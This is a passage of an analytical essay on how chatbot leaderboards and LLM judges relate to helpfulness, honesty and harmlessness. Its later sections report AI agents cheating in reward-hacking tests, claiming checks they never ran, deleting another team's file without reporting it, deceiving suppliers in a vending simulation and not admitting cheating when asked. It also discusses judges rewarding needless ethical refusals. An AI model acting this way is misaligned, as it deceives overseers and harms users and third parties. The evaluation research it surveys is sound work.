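$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

where $\hat\beta_k$ is the measured rating of version $k$. In words, the best of several scores tends to be higher than a typical one, even if the versions are identical and differ only in luck.

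Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the simulated ratings and their spread were arbitrary. This is a fair criticism, because the gain depends directly on the spread.

Arena's figure is a plausible estimate of the effect of luck alone. If each version gets 3,000 votes and 30% of them are ties, chance typically moves a rating by about 5 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical versions would be rated about 12 points too high. If luck were the only cause, new votes would remove the error, as Arena argued.

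But the versions a company tests are not identical. If Meta's 27 versions really differed in their appeal to voters, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-scoring version would be about 39 points more popular than the average one, and it would keep that lead however many new votes were collected. Singh and colleagues found a hint of such differences when they submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model that did about equally well on internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them, though their margins of error overlapped slightly.

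Arena regards this kind of gain as legitimate because a good benchmark should help developers find their best models. That is right if the version voters like most is also the most helpful. But if the versions have similar knowledge and skill, voters may be choosing mainly on style, and the published rating can rise without the model getting better at its tasks.

Arena also replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this disappointing because a company can still use the scores to choose which version to release. Willison wanted a note beside each leading model listing how many versions its developer had tested and the scores of the others. Even Arena's own safeguard failed in Maverick's case, because Meta advertised the rating of a version it did not release.

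### Learning from the votes

Private tests also give developers data. When a battle includes a company's model, the user's prompt usually goes to that company's servers, so a company whose models appear in more battles learns more about what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent. On some days a single model from either company took part in 34 percent of battles, while no model from Reka, a small company, ever exceeded 3.3 percent.

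Arena also disputed the share of data going to open models, which it put at 40.9 percent, not 8.8. The gap comes mostly from different definitions of "open". Singh and colleagues gave 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and another 29.7 percent for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download but whose licences are more restrictive. These add up to 38.6 percent, close to Arena's figure. By either total, Google and OpenAI together received about as much data as all the open models.

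To measure the effect of such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
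|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the models' knowledge stayed the same or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of a test instead of the skill it is meant to measure. Some of the gain probably came from such peculiarities, since more than 7 percent of Arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

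MMLU is a poor test of that explanation, though, because practice with real users' requests could make a model better at following instructions without teaching it new facts, and a multiple-choice test would not measure that improvement. Arena is also right that an AI judge is not equivalent to a crowd of voters, and such judges have their own bias toward longer answers. But Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6 percent between ArenaHard's ranking and Arena's, so some of the gain probably carries over to human votes. The experiment makes it likely that Arena data helps a model on Arena, but it doesn't measure how many rating points the data is worth or how much of the improvement users would notice elsewhere.

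### The rules in late 2026

Arena first revised its policy in May 2025, when it began marking a rating as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. It removed the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the rating of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in after the release. The new votes correct for a version's lucky early score, but they don't remove any real difference in appeal between the versions.

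Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules in force in October 2026, which are stricter about early releases. A company that wants a model ranked before its public launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also make the model generally available within two weeks and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes it from the ranking until it is retested.

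Arena made two smaller changes to its rules during 2026. In April, developers could still choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, so a company could have made its model chattier on Arena than elsewhere. The October rules no longer include that option or any mention of showing new and leading models more often, although Arena can still adjust how often a model appears to improve the user's experience.

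Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing the score of every version a company tests and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Arena did adopt their suggestion of a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost disappeared from battles while the official list named only 47. But developers may still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw any version they like. Meta could no longer keep a rating for a model it did not release, but it could still test 27 versions and release the one voters liked best without having to disclose the other 26.

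## Win-rate leaderboards judged by language models

A developer with 27 versions of a chatbot would need tens of thousands of votes to compare them all on Arena. Many developers and researchers save time by using an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers in place of a human voter. Popular benchmarks of this kind in 2024 included AlpacaEval (about $10 per model) and Arena-Hard (about $20). Many papers on new training methods relied mainly on such scores, so the judge's preferences probably affected both how models ranked and which methods other developers adopted.

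### How a judge produces a win rate

AlpacaEval has a fixed list of 805 requests that resemble what people typed into the public demo of an early chatbot called Alpaca. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. The model being tested answers every request, and so does a baseline model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A judge that also runs on GPT-4 Turbo reads the two answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities:

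$$\text{win rate}(m) = \frac{100}{805} \sum_{x} f(z_m, z_b, x)$$

Here $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the tested model's and the baseline's answers to request $x$, and $f$ is the judge's probability. The baseline scores 50 percent against itself under this formula.

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), Li, Chiang and colleagues drew Arena-Hard's 500 prompts from 200,000 that Arena's users had written. GPT-4 Turbo scored each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy, and the researchers sampled from the topics that scored well. The judge model writes its own answer to a prompt, then rates a pair of answers on a five-point scale from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. It rates each pair twice, with the order swapped, so each model gets 1,000 judgments. A Bradley-Terry fit converts these judgments into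 a win rate against an early version of GPT-4.

The same judge scores every model's answers to the same prompts, so the result can't depend on which voters a model happens to get, as it can on Arena. But Arena-Hard's fixed prompts leave out most of what would test harmlessness. Li and colleagues removed offensive content, and most of the remaining prompts are technical problems that seldom warrant a refusal.

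The judges get more detailed instructions than Arena's voters do. AlpacaEval's judge is told to choose the best answer from a human perspective, for a leaderboard of accurate and preferred answers. Arena-Hard's judge is told to identify mistakes, then consider whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise. Of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Arena-Hard's instruction names only helpfulness, and AlpacaEval's names none. Accuracy is part of honesty, but neither instruction mentions harm or covers whether an answer is suitably confident.

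### Longer answers and the length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval's original designers knew that its language-model judge favored long answers. They did not correct for this because people in their data had a similar bias. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, however, developers could raise a model's score just by making its answers longer.

Dubois and colleagues showed how much the level of detail affects win rates by testing GPT-4 Turbo against its own ordinary answers. It won 64.3 percent of the time when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9 percent when told to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information. By the rating formula, changing that one instruction made a difference of about 310 points, although the model's knowledge and skill were the same.

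Their solution was to fit a regression to the judge's decisions and then remove the part due to length:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline. In the second term, $\Delta$ is the difference in length, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $\phi_m$ measures how much length affects this model's results. The tanh function levels off, so once an answer is far longer than its rival, extra length has little effect. The last term accounts for some requests being harder than others for the baseline. Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were the same length. Arena's style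 control, introduced four months later, works on the same principle.

With this adjustment, the detailed version of GPT-4 Turbo won 51.6 percent of the time and the concise one 41.9 percent, a difference of about 70 rating points. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. On the leaderboard, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places. Open-source models trained on human feedback fell the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the bias toward long answers.

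The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues treated Arena as a "silver standard" but acknowledged that its voters might focus on surface features more than on factuality. A judge that agrees more closely with those voters will also miss more of the errors they miss.

Length is only one part of presentation. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* describes a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, in which GPT-4o often changed its verdict after researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists. In a separate test, changing the length of answers reversed 36.6 percent of its verdicts. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer judges may be more consistent.

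### Style against correctness

A judge could favor long answers and still rank models in roughly the right order. To check this, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared Arena-Hard scores with results on 19 existing tests with known answers. They grouped the tests under world knowledge, instruction following and safety, as stand-ins for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows three small models after training on preference data. The models differ in the example answers used in the previous training stage.

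| Example answers | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4% |
| UltraChat | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8% |
| Magpie | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8% |

The Magpie model won more than three times as often as the Tulu model but did worse on all three groups of tests. Only the difference in instruction following is within the margins of error. Preference training had raised the Magpie model's win rate from 18.0 to 40.8 percent. It also raised the model's safety score by 5.0 points but lowered its world knowledge score by 1.8, so the higher win rate reflected some real improvement.

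Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges' preferences don't correlate with concrete measures of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. World knowledge is only a loose proxy for honesty, but a model that does worse on all three measures should not win by that margin unless the judge is rewarding something else.

Human votes agreed better with tests that have known answers. Among eight leading models, Arena's ratings, which come from human votes, had correlations of 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, two collections of such tests. The ratings from Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as the judge, had correlations of only 0.40 and 0.51, although they correlated well with Arena's (0.81). Eight models are too few to establish the size of the gap, but the judge seems to have reproduced the voters' preferences while being somewhat less sensitive to substance.

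To find out what the judge, GPT-4o mini, was rewarding, Feuer and colleagues made one kind of change at a time to all of their highest-scoring model's answers. They also told the judge to consider correctness, safety, completeness, conciseness and style.

| Change to the answers | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
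| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Some of the errors were serious, such as saying that a condition never holds when it always does. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the error was in one place, and shortening the answer may have removed useful content. Still, a reader can ignore an irritating tone more safely than a reversed fact. The judge's preferences resemble those of the crowd raters in Wu and Aji's study, who barely penalized minor errors and disliked short answers, but this judge had explicit instructions to consider correctness and conciseness.

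### Judges and refusals

LLM judges differ from human voters most clearly on refusals. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B judge the 49,938 Arena battles from the earlier study of refusals. The standard judging instruction he used covered qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy but not harm. The table counts each tie as half a win.

| Type of answer | Arena users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
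|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 51.5% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 52.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Ethical refusal | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Technical refusal | 35.5% | 34.0% | 28.5% |

Users penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judge models, Llama and GPT-4o, penalized technical refusals more. A model that refused a tenth of its prompts on ethical grounds would lose about 16 rating points with users, 12 with Llama and 7 with GPT-4o.

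Pasch highlights a larger contrast, that ethical refusals won 8 percent of battles judged by users but 31 percent of those judged by GPT-4o. This nearly fourfold difference exaggerates the disagreement, because GPT-4o declared far fewer ties. Ethical refusals lost about half their battles under both judges, so almost all of the increase in wins came from fewer ties. Technical refusals also tied less often under GPT-4o, but their losses rose more than their wins. GPT-4o therefore does seem to judge ethical refusals in particular more favorably than users do. The result also held when Pasch adjusted for the opponent's type of answer and for length and relevance. An ethical refusal then reduced the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o.

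Pasch suggests that developers have trained judge models to treat refusals as responsible behaviour, and that the models apply the same standard when they judge. It may also matter that a judge model reads a refusal of someone else's request, while an Arena voter was refused help they wanted. The data can't separate these explanations, but they rule out a general tolerance of unhelpful answers, because the judges weren't lenient about technical refusals.

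OpenAI's moderation filter did not flag most of the prompts that drew ethical refusals in these battles, and Pasch did not check whether the judges were more lenient when a refusal was justified. The results therefore don't show that judges measure harmlessness and voters don't. A judge that gives credit for declining a light-hearted joke is misjudging helpfulness. Pasch takes no position on whether users or judges are right.

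The same refusal can therefore help a model on one leaderboard and hurt it on the other. If two otherwise equal models turn down a request, one for ethical reasons and the other by saying it lacks the ability, the first does better with a judge and the second with Arena's users, though neither has helped anyone. A developer who tunes a chatbot on a judge's verdicts will also see a smaller penalty for caution than users would impose. If that chatbot later serves as a judge, its verdicts may be even more lenient. Pasch warns about this feedback loop.

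The disagreement barely affects the correlation between the two kinds of ranking, because refusals are rare and Arena-Hard's prompts seldom call for them. A judge can reproduce Arena's ranking of models almost perfectly and still rate responses differently from Arena's voters on the few prompts where harmlessness matters.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

Chatbots tend to favour their own answers when they act as judges. Arena reported in September 2026 that models chose their own answers 70 percent more often than people did. At that rate, a model whose answers people chose in 40 percent of battles would choose them itself in 68 percent. The increase can't be the same for every model, because a model that people chose 60 percent of the time would have to choose itself 102 percent of the time.

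A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so Arena used people's choices as the yardstick. This accounts for differences in quality as long as people can recognize the better answer. But some of the gap between a judge's choices and people's could come from tastes that all LLM judges share, such as a liking for long answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of LLM judges in several languages, removes the effect of these shared tastes. It measures how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges.

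*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared judges only with one another. Eight models answered medical questions, and each then ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. Every judge did this, including those whose answers were among the weakest, so better answers can't fully explain the gap.

Why a judge prefers its own answers matters most for honesty. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that much self-preference was justified because the judge's own answer was better, but that harmful self-preference persisted when the judge had made a mistake. A judge is therefore especially likely to miss a false claim that it would make too, and asking it to check more carefully may not help.

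In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), judges used rubrics (written scoring guides) to score answers from three models, and none of the models got a detectable advantage from judges of its own family. The largest effect was 0.035 standard deviations, and it was a disadvantage. Arena's finding concerns which answers judges prefer rather than how they score them on rubrics, and this difference in task may explain some of the disagreement.

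A judge model's bias towards its own answers distorts a ranking less when that model is only the baseline. AlpacaEval used GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline, so this bias would have lowered nearly every other model's win rate without changing their order much. The order is more likely to change when the ranked models include some closely related to the judge, because the judge may favour their answers too.

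### Scoring each property separately

A developer could try to address these problems by telling the judge to score helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness separately instead of giving a single verdict, then publishing all three scores or combining them with stated weights. This would be an improvement only if the scores measured different things. They might not if the judge shows what psychologists call the "halo effect", a rater's tendency to let one overall impression influence every separate rating.

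In an early test, Feuer and colleagues compared four judges' scores on each of five criteria with the overall scores the same judges gave. The average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and only 0.11 for conciseness. The judges could therefore separate at least conciseness from the other criteria, perhaps because length is easy to see. The high correlations don't prove a halo effect, since a better model may really be more complete and more correct. But the style score predicts the overall score almost perfectly, so it adds almost no information.

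*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that model judges often conflate criteria as different as fluency and relevance. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) studied essays by language learners and found that a model's overall score sometimes predicted human scores on a single aspect better than the model's score for that aspect did. Good essays tend to be good in most respects, so a judge can appear to measure grammar while measuring general quality. The same could happen with chatbots if researchers test an honesty score mainly on answers that are good or bad in every respect. Answers that are confident but wrong, or useful but dangerous, would be a harder test.

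Researchers can also ask the judge about one criterion at a time instead of requesting all the scores together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main method to avoid halo effects. Separate questions should reduce the influence of one score on the next, but the judge still reads the same answer each time and may be swayed by the same features. *PRIMEAPE* found signs of this with length. On most criteria, most of its twelve judges favoured longer answers more than people did. When people called two answers equal on a criterion and the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer one in 54 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the criterion.

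Human raters have the same weakness, perhaps more strongly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) estimated how closely the separate scores for an essay moved together after allowing for the writer's real ability. On one set of essays, the figure was 0.19 for the typical LLM judge, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. On another, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. However, the human figures depended heavily on the calibration method, and the researchers regard the question as unresolved. The results give no reason to expect replacing LLM judges with people to keep the scores distinct.

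A separate honesty score also requires a judge that notices dishonesty. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) made small edits to texts, some changing only the wording and others the meaning, and human annotators confirmed the direction of each change. Its seven judges scored 0.945 for staying steady when only the wording changed, but 0.319 for responding to changes in meaning. They were better at noticing when a claim was broadened to cover more cases than when it was stated with more certainty. For example, if the original claim was "this drug may help some patients", they would be more likely to react to "this drug may help most patients" than to "this drug helps some patients". Stating a claim more firmly than the evidence allows is a common way for a chatbot to mislead people, and these judges largely missed it. They missed it consistently, so checking whether several judges agreed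 would not have exposed the problem.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that more detailed rubrics make judges more accurate on standard samples but less accurate on adversarial ones, which are designed to fool them. A rubric can lead the judge to ignore everything not listed in it, and each added criterion creates another way for the scores to interfere with one another. This is a particular concern when developers use the judge in training, because a chatbot rewarded for high scores may learn to produce answers on which the rubric fails.

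## Preference rank beside separate tests of honesty and safety

An LLM judge often misses dishonesty, but a researcher can set up situations where it is easy to recognize. Several companies and institutes now publish tests of this kind for honesty and harmlessness, so we can compare the results with the preference rankings. If the models that rank high also do well on the tests, a buyer could use the ranking as a rough guide to helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, even if voters never notice a false claim or a dangerous answer.

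### Capability as a common cause

The best evidence for this comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), who asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety tests measure anything besides general ability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of scores varies most, to reduce them to one capability score for each model:

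$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s standardized score on test $j$, and $v_j$ is the weight of that test. This single score captured 71 percent of the variation in the models' results. The researchers then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

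| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | An LLM judge likes the answers | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Voters like the answers | 0.62 |
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | The model avoids harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | The model doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

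For comparison, ordinary tests of ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. TruthfulQA and ETHICS therefore behaved like further tests of ability. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could use either test to present gains in capability as gains in safety, which they call "safetywashing".

Their results suggest that models that do better in Arena's votes should also score higher on TruthfulQA. But this could happen even if no voter cared about truth. In a primary school, children with bigger feet tend to read better because they tend to be older. Similarly, greater capability may make a model's answers both more popular and more accurate.

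If capability is the only link between two measures, their correlation should be roughly the product of their correlations with capability. For Arena and TruthfulQA, that is 0.62 × 0.81, or about 0.50. Finding a correlation of 0.50 would therefore be no evidence that voters reward truthfulness itself, while finding 0.70 would be some evidence, because a correlation of about 0.43 would remain after adjusting for capability.

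The same reasoning predicts that the models voters liked would also tend to be more sycophantic, since the product is 0.62 × −0.67, or about −0.41. Both predictions come from the same 2024 models, so a shared cause can improve one kind of honesty while worsening another.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the difference may be between tests of knowledge and tests of behaviour. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize the right thing to do, and more capable models are better at that. The sycophancy test measures what the model does. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring, and their calibration results support this warning.

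Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is part of honesty. Researchers commonly measure it in two ways. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, while calibration error compares the stated confidence with how often the model is right at that level. For example, a model that is right 60 percent of the time and always says it is 60 percent sure has no calibration error, while one that is right 90 percent of the time and always says it is 99 percent sure is overconfident by 9 points. Yet the overconfident model has the better Brier score, 0.10 against 0.24 (lower is better), because it is right more often. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. Whether a researcher finds that honesty rises with capability or hardly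 does can therefore depend on which measure they use.

Some of these relationships have since changed. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 are far more capable than the models of 2024, but they were among the less sycophantic models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, so greater capability doesn't always come with more sycophancy.

### Popularity and Phare

Giskard, a company that sells security testing for AI agents, compared Arena's ranking with honesty tests more directly. It tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish on its own benchmark (*Phare*, 2025). Some questions asked for facts. Others contained a false premise, such as a nonexistent agreement between France and Italy, and a good answer had to point out the error.

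Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, reported from the first results that the models ranked highest on Arena were not necessarily the most resistant to making things up. A few exceptions would be enough to support this claim, and Dora gave no correlation. Models were also up to 15 percent worse at debunking a false claim when the user sounded sure of it, and telling them to be brief lowered their resistance to hallucination by up to 20 percent. Dora attributed the effect of brevity to the space a proper correction takes.

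*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) added newer models and compared the benchmark's scores with Arena ratings. A high rating strongly predicted resistance to hallucination overall, but had almost no link with a model's willingness to challenge a false premise. This second finding is uncertain, because the same article lists misinformation among the areas where more capable models do better. Berenstein suggests that voters may prefer models that don't contradict them.

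If that is right, two effects could be cancelling out. More capable models would be better at spotting a false premise, but voters would penalize them for mentioning it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study of Arena battles suggests that voters do favor wrongful agreement, but only by a few rating points, which seems too little to cancel a strong effect of capability.

In Giskard's *In-depth Analysis*, ratings accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in bias scores ($R^2$ = 0.01). However, the bias test rewards consistency, so a model that writes stereotyped stories and judges them acceptable can score as well as one that writes neutral stories. The result is therefore weak evidence about which models are less harmful.

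Every Anthropic model resisted more than 75 percent of jailbreak attempts. Every Google model except Gemini 3 Pro resisted fewer than 50 percent, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had led Arena's ranking in April 2025. Model size made no meaningful difference. Berenstein attributes the gap to how much effort each company puts into safety. A voter asking an ordinary question would not see this gap.

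### The top of the table

A common cause explains more of the correlation between scores when the models differ widely in capability. Ren and colleagues' chat models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. Over a range that wide, the better model is likely to be better at almost everything. Among models of similar capability, the correlation is probably weaker, just as foot size predicts reading ability much less well within a single school year than across children of all ages.

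Most buyers choose between models near the top, where Arena's votes no longer follow capability closely. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 first on its index of coding, science and other work, with 58 points. GPT-6 Astra had 57, GPT-6.1 Sol had 55, and Gemini 4 Argon had 50. On Arena's text ranking four weeks later, Gemini 4 Argon was second and no OpenAI model was in the top fifteen. The index includes more technical work than Arena's mix of prompts, so neither order is wrong. But if votes don't track capability among these models, buyers can't assume that the more popular ones are more capable and therefore more honest.

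Arena's own fact-checks, which covered models of all levels, found only a weak positive correlation between votes and factual accuracy.

### Arena's Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026 Arena published the Alignment Index, a separate measure of how AI agents behave. It compares 27 models by their rates of three kinds of failure, over about 90,000 sessions in which an agent did real work for a user. The first is unauthorized action, such as deleting files without permission. The second is false attribution, or crediting something to a person or source it did not come from. The third is deceptive completion, such as an agent claiming to have run checks it never ran.

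GPT-6.1 Sol led with 87.9 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 83.2 and Grok 4.7 with 82.7. Arena found that newer generations of models were generally better aligned, but even the leading models still failed in important ways.

A reader would not have picked out these three from the vote-based text ranking. On 22 November, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 were outside its top fifteen. New releases had probably pushed some models down in the intervening six weeks, but that can't fully explain their positions, because Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the ranking in February, was still seventh.

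Arena's agent ranking is a closer comparison, because it covers the same kind of work. It has no battles. As Arena (2026) explains, the platform assigns a model to each session at random, measures how the session went, and compares each model's average with that of a baseline mix of models. Random assignment means that a model can't do well just by attracting easier tasks. The version launched in June 2026 averaged five signals:

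| Signal | What counts in the model's favour | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on the task is "approve" | User |
| Praise or complaint | The user's praise outnumbers complaints | User |
| Steerability | The user accepts a fix after correcting the agent | User |
| Bash recovery | The agent needs few further commands after one fails | Computer |
| Tool hallucination | The agent doesn't call a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

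Three of the five signals therefore depend on the user's approval, although nobody votes between two answers. Suppose an agent writes that all its tests passed when it ran none, and the user believes it and clicks "approve". The agent ranking counts this as a success, while the Alignment Index should count it as a deceptive completion. Arena calls presenting unfinished work as complete "bluffing", and found that agents do this less often than they openly leave part of a job undone.

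Arena revised the signals in November, and the agent ranking of 6 December lists four: task completion, praise or complaint, steerability, and reliability with bash (a tool for running commands). Arena (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 first, Claude Opus 5.5 second and GPT-6.1 Sol tenth, with no Grok model in the top fifteen. Opus 5.5 does well on both this ranking and the October index, but the most aligned model on the index was well behind it in the agent ranking. We can't calculate a useful correlation from three models, especially when Arena made the two lists two months apart.

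### Grok 4.7 on two tests of behaviour

Grok 4.7 looked very different in a test that the security company Gray Swan published on 1 December. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a benchmark that tests 20 models for reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the benchmark's 25 scenarios, which include chances to tamper with a scoring program or cross a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

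The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, gives most of the cheating rates from Gray Swan's test. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each cheated in 4.1 percent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent, and only Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often, at 62.8 percent. Grok 4.7 was half a point behind Opus 5.5 on Arena's index but cheated about twelve times as often.

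Both results could be correct, because the tests give a model different numbers of opportunities to misbehave:

$$\text{failures per session} = P(\text{opportunity}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{opportunity})$$

Gray Swan designs every scenario around an opportunity to cheat, so its test roughly measures the probability that a model cheats when it has the chance. In ordinary work, most sessions may offer no tempting shortcut. If 2 percent of sessions did, and the models behaved as they did in Gray Swan's test, Grok 4.7 would cheat in about 1 percent of all sessions and Opus 5.5 in about 0.1 percent. More common failures, such as overstating what the agent had checked, could easily outweigh that difference in Arena's index.

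Cheating is also easier to detect in Gray Swan's test, because Gray Swan planted the shortcuts and knows where they are. Anyone assessing a real session has to recognize a shortcut from the record, so an agent that hides its shortcuts well could look better in real sessions than it should.

The disagreement may be partly about definitions. An agent that exploits a loophole and openly says so has cheated, but it has not deceived anyone about finishing the job. The deleted file, though, looks like a failure on either test. Gray Swan's average also depends on which scenarios it chose. With only 25 scenarios, a model that cheated every time in five and never in the rest would score 20 percent, and replacing those five could bring its rate to zero.

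Gray Swan's test still matters to people whose work seldom involves such temptations. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported the view that small cheats are a warning about high-stakes settings. Anthropic research from August 2026 gives this view some support because, according to InternetUA, models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

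### Other tests, other orders

Earlier results from the UK government put the leading companies in a different order. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it is outside the scope of the task or breaks the rules in order to reach the goal by a shortcut. It doesn't assume that the model meant to deceive. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reported the rates in 475 runs of hacking exercises for each model:

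| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

All three OpenAI models cheated more often than the two Anthropic models, although the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to chance. On Gray Swan's test in December, however, OpenAI's newest model did best. OpenAI may have improved its training between the two tests, or its models may cheat more in hacking exercises than in office work. AISI thinks such behaviour depends heavily on how a company trains a model, and not only on the model's capability, which is another reason not to expect honesty to rise automatically with capability or rank.

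AISI also found that models did not always admit to cheating when asked, and that reading their written reasoning did not expose every case. Tests that rely on a model's own account of its work will therefore miss some dishonesty.

The model that led the Alignment Index does less well on a test of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) gives its hallucination rate as 54 percent, meaning that when the model failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 54 percent of the time instead of declining to answer. A model can therefore report its own actions fairly honestly and still guess at facts, so calling either result its honesty score would be misleading.

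Agents can also be honest with users and dishonest with other people. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. All three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The suppliers don't get to rate the model, and neither do people who receive a scam email. Raters for the Alignment Index choose the agent that "best aligns with your intent and reports honestly", and an owner who wanted only profit might have had no complaint.

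### Tests of harmful requests

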